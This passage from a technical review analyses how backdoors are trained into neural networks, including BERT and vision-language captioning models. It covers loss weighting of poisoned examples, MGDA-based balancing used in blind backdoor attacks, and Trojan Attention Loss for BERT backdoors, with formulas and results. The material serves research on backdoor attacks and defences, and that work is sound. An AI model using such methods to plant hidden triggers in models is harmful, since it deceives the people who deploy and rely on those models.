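| 100 | 50% | 99% | 67% | 101.6 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.9 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that a larger weight raises the attack success rate and leaves clean performance largely unaffected. Their results at a weight of 10 contradict the claim about clean performance, since CIDEr fell by a third and the three other measures of caption quality also fell. At a weight of 100, all four were higher than at a weight of 1.

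The damage to captions at a weight of 10 seems more likely to come from a training run that went wrong than from the weight itself, since a weight of 100 does not damage them. One of the comparison attacks, which blends a second picture into the image, had a similar drop on the same model and dataset (to 66.5) but not on two larger datasets. The paper reports no repeated runs or random seeds, so readers can't tell whether the cause was an unlucky run or the weight. If the run did fail, its ASR of 33% is also unreliable.

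The success rates also rest on very few images. All four are multiples of a third, rounded to the nearest whole number, so as few as three triggered test images could have produced them. Rates for other concepts on this dataset, such as 85.7% and 88.9%, match six out of seven and eight out of nine. With three images, the true rate could be as high as 63% if none succeeded and as low as 37% if all did, each at 95% confidence. With six images, those bounds would be 39% and 61%. The upward trend is plausible, but the exact rates are very uncertain.

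### Which loss did they use?

The printed formula averages the clean and poisoned losses separately, so the poisoning rate doesn't affect their relative weight. At $\gamma=1$, the poisoned examples hold half of the total weight despite being 1% of the data, so each one has 99 times the weight of a clean example. At $\gamma=1{,}000$, each has 99,000 times the weight.

This is hard to reconcile with the results, because an ASR of zero would be surprising if half of the loss came from poisoned captions. Shen and colleagues also say they introduced the weight to prevent failures at low poisoning rates, which separate averages would already have prevented. Their appendix lists learning rates, batch sizes and weights, but not how the code computed the averages within a batch. The reading in which the weight multiplies each example fits the results better, though this is an inference. Under that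 reading, the backdoor started to work when poisoned captions contributed somewhere between 1% and 50% of the loss.

Under either reading, the good captions at high weights are less surprising than they look. Each poisoned caption is the ordinary caption with a phrase inserted, so training on it also teaches the model to describe images. If the backdoor replaced the whole output, the poisoned examples would not teach this, and a weight of 1,000 might damage the captions far more.

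Even here, the extra weight may have reduced the model's performance. On COCO, the largest of the datasets, the backdoored LLaVA scored 118.0 on CIDEr, compared with 137.8 for the clean model. Four of the five comparison attacks stayed above 134. The comparison attacks used other triggers and poisoning rates, so the weight may not account for the whole difference.

The researchers used a weight of only 10 for BLIP-2, another image-captioning model. They present this as a difference between the models, but they also trained the two differently. BLIP-2's training used a learning rate one twentieth of LLaVA's, twice as many passes through Flickr8k, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that LLaVA's training lacked. They also kept the BLIP-2 checkpoint with the highest ASR on validation data, but kept the last checkpoint for LLaVA. BLIP-2's ASR with "dog" as the trigger was 83%, so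 the lower weight did not produce an equally reliable backdoor.

With "uniform" as the trigger and BLIP-2 as the model, raising the share of poisoned data from 1% to 2% increased the attack success rate (ASR) from 16.7% to 60%. Raising the weight of poisoned examples from 1 to 30 also increased the ASR, and Shen and colleagues found that this harmed the captions less than adding poisoned data did. Larger weights also increased the ASR in fewer passes through the data.

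### Why a weight can fade

Outside security research, giving some training examples more weight than others is called importance weighting. People use it to compensate for rare classes, or for differences between the training data and the data a model will be used on. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that its effect often disappears with long enough training.

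In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. For each of 17 weightings, the researchers also took a majority vote among networks trained with nine different random seeds. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed about a given test image. Among networks with the same weighting and different seeds, 78% agreed. By this rough comparison, changing the class weights altered the final predictions no more than changing the seed did.

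The reason lies in the margin, $m$, which for two classes is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other. A positive margin means that the network classifies the example correctly. For large margins, cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

Giving an example a weight of 1,000 has the same effect as subtracting $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ from that example's margin. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, which increases the margins but not the subtracted amount. The weight therefore matters less as the margins grow. Subtracting 6.9 nearly cancels a margin of 7 but reduces a margin of 700 by only about 1%.

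Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a straight boundary can separate a linear classifier's training data, gradient descent approaches the same boundary with any bounded set of weights. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Giving an example more weight is like adding copies of it at the same point, which doesn't change the gap between the classes.

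Convergence to that boundary is very slow. Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the remaining distance that shrinks as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. The weights also affect the bound's size. They can therefore affect the result of a training run of ordinary length even when they make no difference in the limit.

Byrd and Lipton's experiments with text found that the effect can last for many passes through the training data. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

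Some training settings preserve the effect of weighting examples. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, limits how far the margins can grow, and it restored some of the effect in the experiments. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the margins and did not restore the effect. Weighting also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, but lost it without the normalisation. The experiments did not fully explain why.

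Removing some examples from one class changed the final predictions, and reducing the weight of the other class by the same factor did not reverse the change. By analogy, 300 poisoned examples with a weight of 10 may be a poor substitute for 3,000 different poisoned examples when training is long. The *SilentCall* results also suggest this, since the number of poisoned examples mattered more there than their share of the data.

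### The tail of the loss

The argument depends on how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with a slower one, $1/m^{a}$. A weight then has a different effect:

$$\frac{w}{m^{a}}=\frac{1}{\left(m/w^{1/a}\right)^{a}}.$$

With $a=1$, a weight of 1,000 acts like dividing the margin by 1,000. This shrinks margins of 7 and 700 by the same proportion, so the weight keeps its influence as margins grow. For linear classifiers, the final boundary provably depends on the example weights.

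They then trained neural networks well past the point where the networks classified every training image correctly. On two datasets with unequal groups, weighted training gave up to 9% higher test accuracy with the slower-tailed loss than with cross-entropy. The difference was smaller and noisier for images of cats and dogs than for photographs of faces.

Their theory also casts doubt on the usual practice of weighting a group by the inverse of its frequency. In the linear setting they analysed, with $a=1$ and one class ten times as common as the other, the weight that balances the two is about $10^3$, not 10. The cube comes from how this loss responds to weights, so it does not carry over to cross-entropy. The example still shows that giving two groups equal total weight need not give them equal influence on the result.

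### Why weights help early

If the effect of weights fades during training, their main use is to change the order in which a network learns. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it was improving on all three distinctions together by step 70.

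To explain the order, they analysed a simplified model in which training can adjust each example's internal features freely, and the loss is the squared error. The time the model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number $\sigma$ that measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the table of training labels. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt R$ times as large for a distinction between common classes as for one between rare classes. The last distinction therefore takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn as the first. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the ratio falls to

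$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt R+1},$$

which never exceeds $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. For $R=10$, it falls from 3.2 to 1.13. The model ends up in the same place with or without weights, so the benefit exists only if training stops before the unweighted model catches up.

Early stopping also helped in experiments by Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, who kept the checkpoint with the best weighted accuracy on validation data. Weighted cross-entropy did better at that checkpoint than after full training, because the weights still had an effect.

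### What carries over to backdoors

None of these four papers trains a backdoor, so applying their results to one is an inference. The analogy between poisoned examples and a rare class is also imperfect, because a rare class has its own label, while dirty-label poisoned examples share theirs with ordinary examples of the target class. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model represents only labels, not inputs, so it cannot include a trigger.

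A large network can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples when the trigger is clear, such as a fixed patch. If training is long, networks trained with and without the extra weight should therefore end up much alike, both with the backdoor. The extra weight would mainly make the network learn the backdoor sooner, which fits the faster rise in ASR that Shen and colleagues saw with BLIP-2. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes over the data, so weighting is more likely to affect the finished backdoor there than in a network trained for hundreds of passes.

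Weights can have a permanent effect when clean and triggered inputs overlap, so that no boundary separates them. Xu and colleagues proved that in the non-separable part of a linear problem, the weights help determine the final solution. A short calculation shows what this could mean for a backdoor. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of some training inputs are poisoned, and the model cannot tell these from the others. The probability of the target behaviour that minimises the weighted cross-entropy is

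$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

Without a weight, more than half of these inputs must be poisoned for the target behaviour to be more likely than not. Giving poisoned examples a weight $w$ lowers this threshold to $q=1/(1+w)$, which is about 1% for a weight of 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. Less evidence of the trigger is then enough to produce the target behaviour, so both the ASR and the false activation rate rise.

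Concept-Thresholding Poisoning may be such a case. Dogs are common in Flickr8k, but only 1% of the images are above the threshold, so many pictures of dogs keep their ordinary captions. With only its connector trained, the model has to learn to insert the phrase when a dog is very prominent and leave it out when the dog is less prominent. A large weight could make it insert the phrase in both cases. Shen and colleagues do not report how often the phrase appears in captions for images below the threshold, and a few such errors would hardly change the average caption scores. It is therefore unclear whether a weight of 1,000 taught the model to recognise the trigger better or only made it more likely to insert the phrase.

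### When the victim corrects for rare classes

The person training a model may also rebalance the loss for reasons unrelated to security. Real datasets are often long-tailed, with a few common classes and many rare ones. One standard correction, logit adjustment, adds an offset to each label's score during training based on how common the label is. This offset shifts the margin by a constant, which is equivalent to weighting the loss when the loss has an exponential tail, so the correction works much like reweighting.

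Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, tested how logit adjustment affects five backdoor attacks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and the sinusoidal attack overlays stripes. The label-consistent attack, from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, alters images and adds corner patterns. D²AO is Pang and colleagues' own attack, which also adapts how training crops, rotates or otherwise alters the images. The sinusoidal and label-consistent attacks keep the correct labels. The table shows the ASR without and with logit adjustment.

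| Attack | Common target class | Rare target class | Average over common, medium and rare targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 93.5% → 74.8% | 93.9% → 97.5% | 93.3% → 88.8% |
| WaNet | 95.1% → 92.2% | 96.6% → 98.1% | 95.9% → 95.7% |
| Sinusoidal | 90.8% → 90.5% | 41.4% → 72.8% | 69.2% → 84.1% |
| Label-consistent | 86.7% → 85.7% | 33.7% → 31.2% | 67.9% → 66.3% |
| D²AO | 96.7% → 96.2% | 96.9% → 96.3% | 97.0% → 96.2% |

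Pang and colleagues observe that logit adjustment sometimes hinders an attack, and suggest that it moves the boundary between clean and backdoored images. In their results, it can also help an attack. Whether it helps or hinders seems to depend on the target class. Logit adjustment makes a network more likely to predict rare labels, which helps a backdoor with a rare target label and hinders one that must get images from rare classes labeled as a common class. For the input-aware attack with a common target, the attack success rate on images from rare classes fell from 92% to 64%. The label-consistent attack does not fit this explanation when the target is rare, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs, so the small differences may be noise.

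On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the correction changed the average ASR by about one percentage point or less for four of the attacks and raised it from 30% to 35% for the label-consistent attack. The large effects on CIFAR-10 may therefore not be typical. The imbalance was also milder on CIFAR-100, where the most common class was only ten times the size of the rarest.

Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, and such an attacker could leave the correction out. The results for the sinusoidal and label-consistent attacks are more relevant to an unsuspecting victim, because these attacks alter only the images. Both did badly with a rare target class before any correction. The attacker poisoned half of the target class, which for a rare class is very few images. The study's later supplement reports that with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet,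 the two attacks reached only 3.6% and 0.5% for rare targets, although the network classified clean images more accurately. If an attacker who can alter only the data targets a rare class, the backdoor's success may therefore depend on a correction that the victim chose for other reasons.

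## How can the two losses be balanced automatically?

A fixed loss weight has to suit the whole of training, although the gradients of the two losses change in size and direction along the way. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, the average loss on poisoned examples. With a weight $w$ on the backdoor loss, a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_c+w\,g_b$ changes the clean loss by about

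$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2+w\,g_c\cdot g_b\right),$$

where $\lVert g_c\rVert$ is the length of the gradient. The dot product $g_c\cdot g_b$ is zero when the two gradients are at right angles and negative when they conflict. If they conflict and $w$ is large enough, a step that improves the backdoor makes the model worse at its ordinary task. If $w$ is too small, the backdoor loss rises instead.

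In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict while fine-tuning OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients stayed near −0.4. At that value, the clean loss rises whenever the weighted backdoor gradient is more than 2.5 times as long as the clean gradient, and the backdoor loss rises whenever the weighted backdoor gradient is less than 0.4 times as long. Suppose the unweighted backdoor gradient starts out five times as long as the clean gradient, because the model already does its ordinary task well, and ends up a fifth as long. The backdoor weight must then be at most 0.5 at the start to keep the clean loss from rising, and at least 2 at the end to keep the backdoor loss from rising, so no fixed weight works throughout training.

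Chen and colleagues blame the failure of ordinary backdoor training on this conflict, saying that clean gradients overwhelm the backdoor gradients. But the models they poisoned with older methods also succeeded on only 4.5% to 17.5% of their ordinary tasks. If the clean gradients had simply dominated, that ability should have survived. Strong conflict may not be typical either. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, studied 14 attacks, and *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites it for the finding that a key characteristic of backdoor attacks is that clean and backdoor gradients are at right angles. When they are, a small step on one loss leaves the other unchanged, and the weight affects only how fast each loss falls.

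### The shortest vector between two gradients

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, computes new weights at every step. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to neural networks that learn several tasks at once. For two losses with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, it considers every weighted average

$$d=a\,g_1+(1-a)\,g_2,\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

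If both gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, these averages end on the line segment between the two tips. MGDA picks the shortest one. The squared length of $d$ is a quadratic function of $a$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$(g_1-g_2)\cdot\big(g_2+a\,(g_1-g_2)\big)=0,\qquad a=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2}.$$

If the result is below 0 or above 1, MGDA uses 0 or 1, which means following the shorter gradient alone.

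If $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(0,1)$, then $g_2-g_1=(-2,1)$. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 5, so the weight on $g_1$ is 0.2 and the weight on $g_2$ is 0.8. The combined gradient is $d=(0.4,\,0.8)$, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction. Each loss falls at a rate equal to the dot product of its gradient with $d$, so both fall at the same rate, $2\times0.4=1\times0.8=0.8$. With equal weights, the first loss would fall four times as fast as the second.

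The equal rates are no accident. The derivative condition requires $(g_1-g_2)\cdot d=0$, so $g_1\cdot d=g_2\cdot d$ whenever the weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. For any number of losses, *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives the general guarantee

$$g_i\cdot d\ \ge\ \lVert d\rVert^2,$$

so every loss falls along a small enough step unless $d$ is zero.

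The guarantee matters most when the gradients conflict. Let the clean gradient be $(3,0)$ and the backdoor gradient $(-1,1)$. The table compares MGDA with a plain sum and with PCGrad, which *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) applies to backdoors in speech models. This version of PCGrad removes any part of the backdoor gradient that opposes the clean one, then adds the rest to the clean gradient.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Clean loss | Backdoor loss |
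|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | falls at rate 6 | rises at rate 1 |
| PCGrad, protecting the clean task | (3, 1) | falls at rate 9 | rises at rate 2 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | falls at rate 0.53 | falls at rate 0.53 |

PCGrad used this way protects only the ordinary task, and here it is worse for the backdoor than doing nothing. MGDA lowers both losses, but slowly, because its combined gradient is short. A larger step size can only partly make up for this.

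### Where the algorithm stops

MGDA stops when $d$ is zero. With two losses, this happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Sener and Koltun call such a point Pareto stationary. To a first approximation, no small step from it improves both losses. There are usually many such points, and they can differ greatly in quality. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that MGDA can end at any point in the set of best trade-offs, with no control over which.

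We can see this in a model with one parameter $\theta$ and losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. Every $\theta$ from −1 to 1 is a best trade-off between them. Starting from $\theta=3$, MGDA follows the shorter gradient down to $\theta=1$ and stops there, with the first loss at 0 and the second at 4. Starting from $\theta=-3$, it stops at $\theta=-1$, with those values swapped.

Something similar could happen to a backdoored network. When the gradients are at right angles and the backdoor gradient is a tenth as long as the clean one, the formula puts 99% of the weight on the backdoor. Networks often learn poisoned examples first, and MGDA would then slow learning of the ordinary task to further reduce a backdoor loss that is already low. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), which concerns language-model alignment, describes this bias towards losses with small gradients as a known weakness.

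A common remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length first. For two losses, the formula then gives each a weight of one half, whatever the angle between the gradients, so the method reduces to adding two gradients of equal length. It also treats a loss that is almost minimized the same as one that has barely decreased. *MGDA-Decoupled* instead computes the weights from gradients rescaled by their losses and applies those weights to the original gradients.

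The guarantee also assumes exact gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) points out that these are often unavailable or require too much computation. A batch gives only a noisy estimate, which is particularly poor for the backdoor loss when the batch has few poisoned examples. Optimisers such as Adam further weaken the guarantee because they rescale the step after MGDA has chosen its direction.

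### Blind backdoors

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, applied MGDA to backdoors because their attacker cannot tune the loss weights. The attacker slips malicious code into a software library that computes the training loss. The code creates triggered inputs while the victim's model trains, but the attacker never sees the data, the training or the finished model. Weights chosen in advance might suit one victim's model and damage another's, so the code computes them during training.

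Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on several tasks. In networks that recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel and a physical toy each activated the backdoor 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. A model that judges film reviews learned to rate any review containing a certain director's name as positive, with 98% success. The hardest backdoor, which made a face-counting network identify four particular people instead, reached only 62%. They attributed this to the difficulty of the task, a network not designed for it and very unbalanced data.

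They compared MGDA with fixed weights on just one task. A network read two-digit numbers, but one trigger made it output the product of the digits and another made it output their sum. The fixed setting gave the ordinary loss and the two backdoor losses a weight of one third each.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Product backdoor | Sum backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.8% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
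| Fixed equal weights | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| MGDA | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

The clean network scores 9.6% on sums because a single-digit number is its own digit sum. According to the paper's text, MGDA improves ordinary accuracy by 3% or more, but the figures in its table differ by only 1.56 percentage points. The smaller gain is still useful because it removes more than a quarter of the errors.

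Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried replacing a fixed fraction of each batch with triggered inputs, and they report that MGDA did better than any fixed fraction. A fixed fraction acts like a fixed weight, so this is a second comparison of MGDA with fixed balancing. It is broader than the first because it covers more than one setting.

### Would a well-chosen fixed weight do as well?

Equal weights are a weak baseline for MGDA, since anyone able to repeat the training could try other weights. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that MGDA reaches results that fixed weights cannot. MGDA stops where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the sum of the losses with those weights held fixed also has zero gradient there. Training with those fixed weights might still end up elsewhere, but MGDA's clearest advantage is that nobody has to find suitable weights first. That matters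 a great deal to a blind attacker and much less to one who controls the whole training process, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge.

Evidence from outside security supports the doubt. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares a plain sum of losses with MGDA, PCGrad and other specialised methods. On images that each contain two handwritten digits, with ten runs per method, the confidence intervals overlapped and no method clearly beat the plain sum. Across the other benchmarks, standard measures against overfitting closed any remaining gaps. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting. This might explain why the backdoored network trained with MGDA in the digit experiment slightly outperformed the one without a backdoor, though the 0.3-point gap may also be chance.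 Unlike the tasks in these benchmarks, a backdoor requires different answers for nearly identical inputs, so a plain sum could do worse on backdoors.

Results with several triggers are more favourable to MGDA. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SPBA*, trained speech classifiers with up to five triggers each, such as an angry or a female voice. With five triggers, on four models that recognise spoken commands, the plain sum gave attack success rates of 96.4% to 98.4% with 1,000 to 1,250 poisoned examples. MGDA gave 99.6% to 99.95% with 400 to 500. It also reduced ordinary accuracy by less, 0.5 to 0.8 points compared with 1.2 to 1.5. Using fewer poisoned examples may partly explain the smaller loss of accuracy, but is unlikely to explain the higher success rates. Yao and colleagues tried no other fixed weights and report no repeated runs.

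### An ownership mark with four losses

Hand-tuning gets harder with more losses, because each one multiplies the number of combinations of weights to try. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses MGDA to balance four losses in a backdoor that serves as an ownership mark. The mark must survive model extraction, in which a thief queries the model and trains a copy on its answers. Ordinary marks tend to disappear in the copy because the thief's queries never contain the trigger.

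Lv and colleagues build the trigger from ordinary images, for example by combining a picture of a car with one of an aeroplane in a secret way, and train the model to label the result a bird. They use four losses. The first preserves performance on the ordinary task, and the second teaches the false label. The third keeps the model's output for the combined images close to its output for cars and aeroplanes, which directly opposes the second. The fourth trains the model not to give the false label to other mixtures of the same two classes.

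The mark worked on every test input in all seven protected models. In 15 stolen copies, it worked on an average of 83% of inputs (range 59% to 98%), far above the 30% that the developers require as evidence of theft. It did not survive when the thief could see only the model's predicted labels and not its confidence scores.

Removing the third loss cut the mark's success rate from 100% to 81% in the original model and from 76% to 27% in a copy. Removing the fourth raised the false activation rate on other mixtures from 5% to 52%. These results show that the losses matter, but they don't test MGDA itself. Lv and colleagues give no figures for their claim that fixed weights failed to strike the best balance.

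### A search without weights

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, reject weighted sums, arguing that good coefficients are hard to find. They study a data-only attacker who wants a trigger that is both faint and effective. To show the difficulty, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 while adjusting the trigger, weighting the classification loss by $\alpha$ and the trigger's size by $1-\alpha$. They ran each setting ten times.

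Almost all of the change happened between $\alpha=0.425$ and $\alpha=0.475$. Below that range the trigger was faint and usually failed, and above it the trigger worked but was strong. A search in steps of 0.1 would miss this range entirely. Within it, the results varied widely between repetitions, especially at 0.45, so even the right coefficient did not reliably give a trigger that was both faint and effective. These results concern the trade-off between effectiveness and faintness. They do not show that the balance between the clean and poisoned losses is equally delicate, because those two losses share one coefficient in the experiment.

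*LADDER* replaces the weighted sum with an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate triggers, makes new ones by combining and randomly altering old ones, and scores each on every goal separately. One trigger beats another only if it is at least as good on all goals and better on at least one. The search needs no gradients from the victim's network because it scores triggers with a stand-in network. With 5% of the data poisoned, the resulting triggers had attack success rates above 99% on five image datasets.

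The search has no coefficients, but it still depends on a human choice. Many of the surviving triggers were useless in practice, either too strong or too ineffective, so Liu and colleagues set target values for each goal by hand and favoured the triggers closest to them. They also used a different kind of trigger for each method when comparing the search with weighted sums, so the search may not be the only reason for the better results.

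### What balancing costs and what it leaves unsolved

MGDA needs a separate gradient for each loss. According to Sener and Koltun, this multiplies training time roughly by the number of tasks, and Kurin and colleagues note that memory use grows the same way. Sener and Koltun found a shortcut that needs only one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. It assumes that all tasks share one internal representation of the same inputs and have separate output layers. A backdoored network has a single output layer and represents clean and triggered inputs differently, so the shortcut does not directly apply.

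Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the overhead by balancing the losses in only part of the training. When they did this for a tenth of the batches, their film-review model kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy. They concluded that a developer could notice the extra time and memory only by knowing the normal figures for that model and hardware. They recommend reviewing changes to the loss code instead, since the tests in popular libraries checked little more than the shape of the loss.

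*LADDER*'s search takes far more computation. With 10 triggers, 20 generations and 20 passes of retraining for each trigger tested, it needs about 4,200 passes, compared with 200 for training one victim network. Each search pass covers only a subset of the data, so it takes less computation than a full pass.

Adjusting the loss weights during training, as MGDA and the image-captioning attack VLOOD do by different rules, cannot supply information that the examples lack. Where clean and triggered inputs overlap, it can only produce a compromise between the two losses. Because the adjustment is based on training losses, it also does not guarantee a high attack success rate on new inputs, or a low false activation rate unless one of the losses penalises false activations.

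MGDA also balances only the losses it receives separately. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used it to weigh an ordinary loss against a backdoor loss in networks that locate objects in images. One version of the backdoor loss was a sum of three terms, with weights set by hand.

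## What do auxiliary objectives add?

Balancing the clean and backdoor losses cannot help much when the poisoned examples give training little reason to learn the trigger, as often happens when their labels are correct. An auxiliary objective provides a separate reason. It adds a score for something other than the final answer, such as where the network directs its attention or how far its ordinary outputs have drifted:

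$$L=\bar L_{\text{clean}}+\bar L_{\text{poison}}+\mu\,L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength. Some auxiliary objectives strengthen the network's internal response to the trigger, and others protect its ordinary behaviour or change how it represents a concept.

### Directing attention to the trigger

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, introduced Trojan Attention Loss, which acts on the part of a language model that moves information between words. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token of a text as a list of numbers. An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$ for each token $i$, both of length $d$, and converts their dot products into weights:

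$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}.$$

The weights for token $i$ are positive and sum to 1. The head then passes token $i$ a weighted average of information from all the tokens.

The researchers first examined BERT models that were trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews and had an ordinary backdoor. For each attention head, they averaged the attention weight from all tokens to the trigger. Over all heads, this was 0.125 in backdoored models and 0.042 in clean ones. In the top 1% of heads, which is only one or two of BERT's 144, it was 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones. On text without the trigger, the two kinds of model had nearly identical averages.

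Trojan Attention Loss trains the model to produce this pattern, which some detectors also look for. It selects $H$ heads at random in each layer. For a poisoned text of $n$ tokens with the trigger at position $t$, its value is

$$L_{\text{attn}}=-\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^{(h)}_{it},$$

averaged over the poisoned texts. The loss does not apply to clean texts. If the trigger has several tokens, their weights are added together.

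Suppose a text has two ordinary tokens and a trigger, and one head is selected. If the three tokens give the trigger attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is $-(0.2+0.2+0.5)/3=-0.3$. If training raises all three weights to 0.9, the loss falls to −0.9. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every token attends only to the trigger.

The attention loss contains no label, so the ordinary loss on poisoned examples still has to link the trigger to the target label. When those examples are correctly labelled, the ordinary loss has almost no gradient once the model recognises the class from the other words. The attention loss still has a useful gradient at that point, and it continues to lower the attention weights on those words because the weights must sum to 1. This may make the poisoned texts harder to classify without the trigger, much as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* did with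 images by altering them. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

### Where the attention loss helped

Lyu and colleagues added the loss to ten existing attacks and kept each attack's original settings. They tested three models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on three classification tasks (sentiment, toxic language and news topics). For sentiment with BERT, they varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 30%. Most attacks that give poisoned examples wrong labels already worked well without the loss. When the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, the loss helped most at poisoning rates of 5% and below.

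The table shows the ASR for seven of the attacks on the sentiment task, without and with the attention loss. The poisoning rate is 1%, and each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Attack | Method | BERT, wrong labels | BERT, correct labels | RoBERTa, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Inserts a rare word | 99.9% → 100% | 21.8% → 100% | 17.4% → 99.9% |
| AddSent | Inserts a fixed sentence | 99.8% → 100% | 57.6% → 100% | 27.2% → 97.2% |
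| TrojanLM | Inserts a generated sentence | 92.8% → 100% | 60.6% → 99.6% | 48.7% → 90.2% |
| POR | Ties the trigger to a fixed internal output | 100% → 100% | 19.5% → 100% | 15.6% → 41.4% |
| LWP | Poisons the weights layer by layer | 99.8% → 99.9% | 60.1% → 94.5% | 27.6% → 34.6% |
| StyleBkd | Rewrites the text in a biblical style | 60.9% → 74.2% | 38.4% → 49.1% | 36.6% → 74.8% |
| SynBkd | Rewrites the text with a set sentence structure | 60.8% → 67.8% | 36.1% → 43.9% | 37.3% → 41.1% |

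For BERT with correct labels, the average over all ten attacks rose from 42% to 89%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually changed little, although it fell from 93.8% to 80.4% for POR on RoBERTa.

The loss helped least when the trigger was a style or a sentence structure. On the toxic-language task with BERT, it raised StyleBkd only from 39.3% to 40.3% and SynBkd from 58.6% to 60.1%. A rewritten sentence has no separate trigger token for the heads to attend to. If every token counted as part of the trigger, the attention weights on the trigger would always sum to 1, so the loss would be constant and have zero gradient.

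The researchers also varied the loss, using BadNets with correct labels. A strength $\mu$ above about 0.1 was enough, and the number of selected heads per layer, from 2 to 12, made little difference. ASR rose with the share of attention that training forced onto the trigger, and was high once that share passed about 0.6. This is better evidence that attention matters than the original observation, because here the researchers changed the attention and measured the effect.

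Another test applied the attention loss to only one of BERT's 12 layers at a time. BadNets then reached between 27% and 81%, compared with 100% when the loss covered all layers. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the loss should cover every layer, but two other attacks often did worse with the loss on one layer than without it. EP, which changes only the trigger word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), reached 15% to 77% with the loss on one layer and 88.5% without it. For TrojanLM, six of the 12 single-layer results were below the 60.6% it reached without the loss. Either applying the loss to a single layer weakens these attacks, or results vary too much between runs for the individual figures to be reliable.

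### Preserving ordinary outputs

A backdoor can also fail by damaging the model's ordinary behaviour. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, studied an attacker who starts with a finished model $M$ and wants a backdoored model $M'$ that behaves the same on ordinary inputs. Their loss compares the two models directly:

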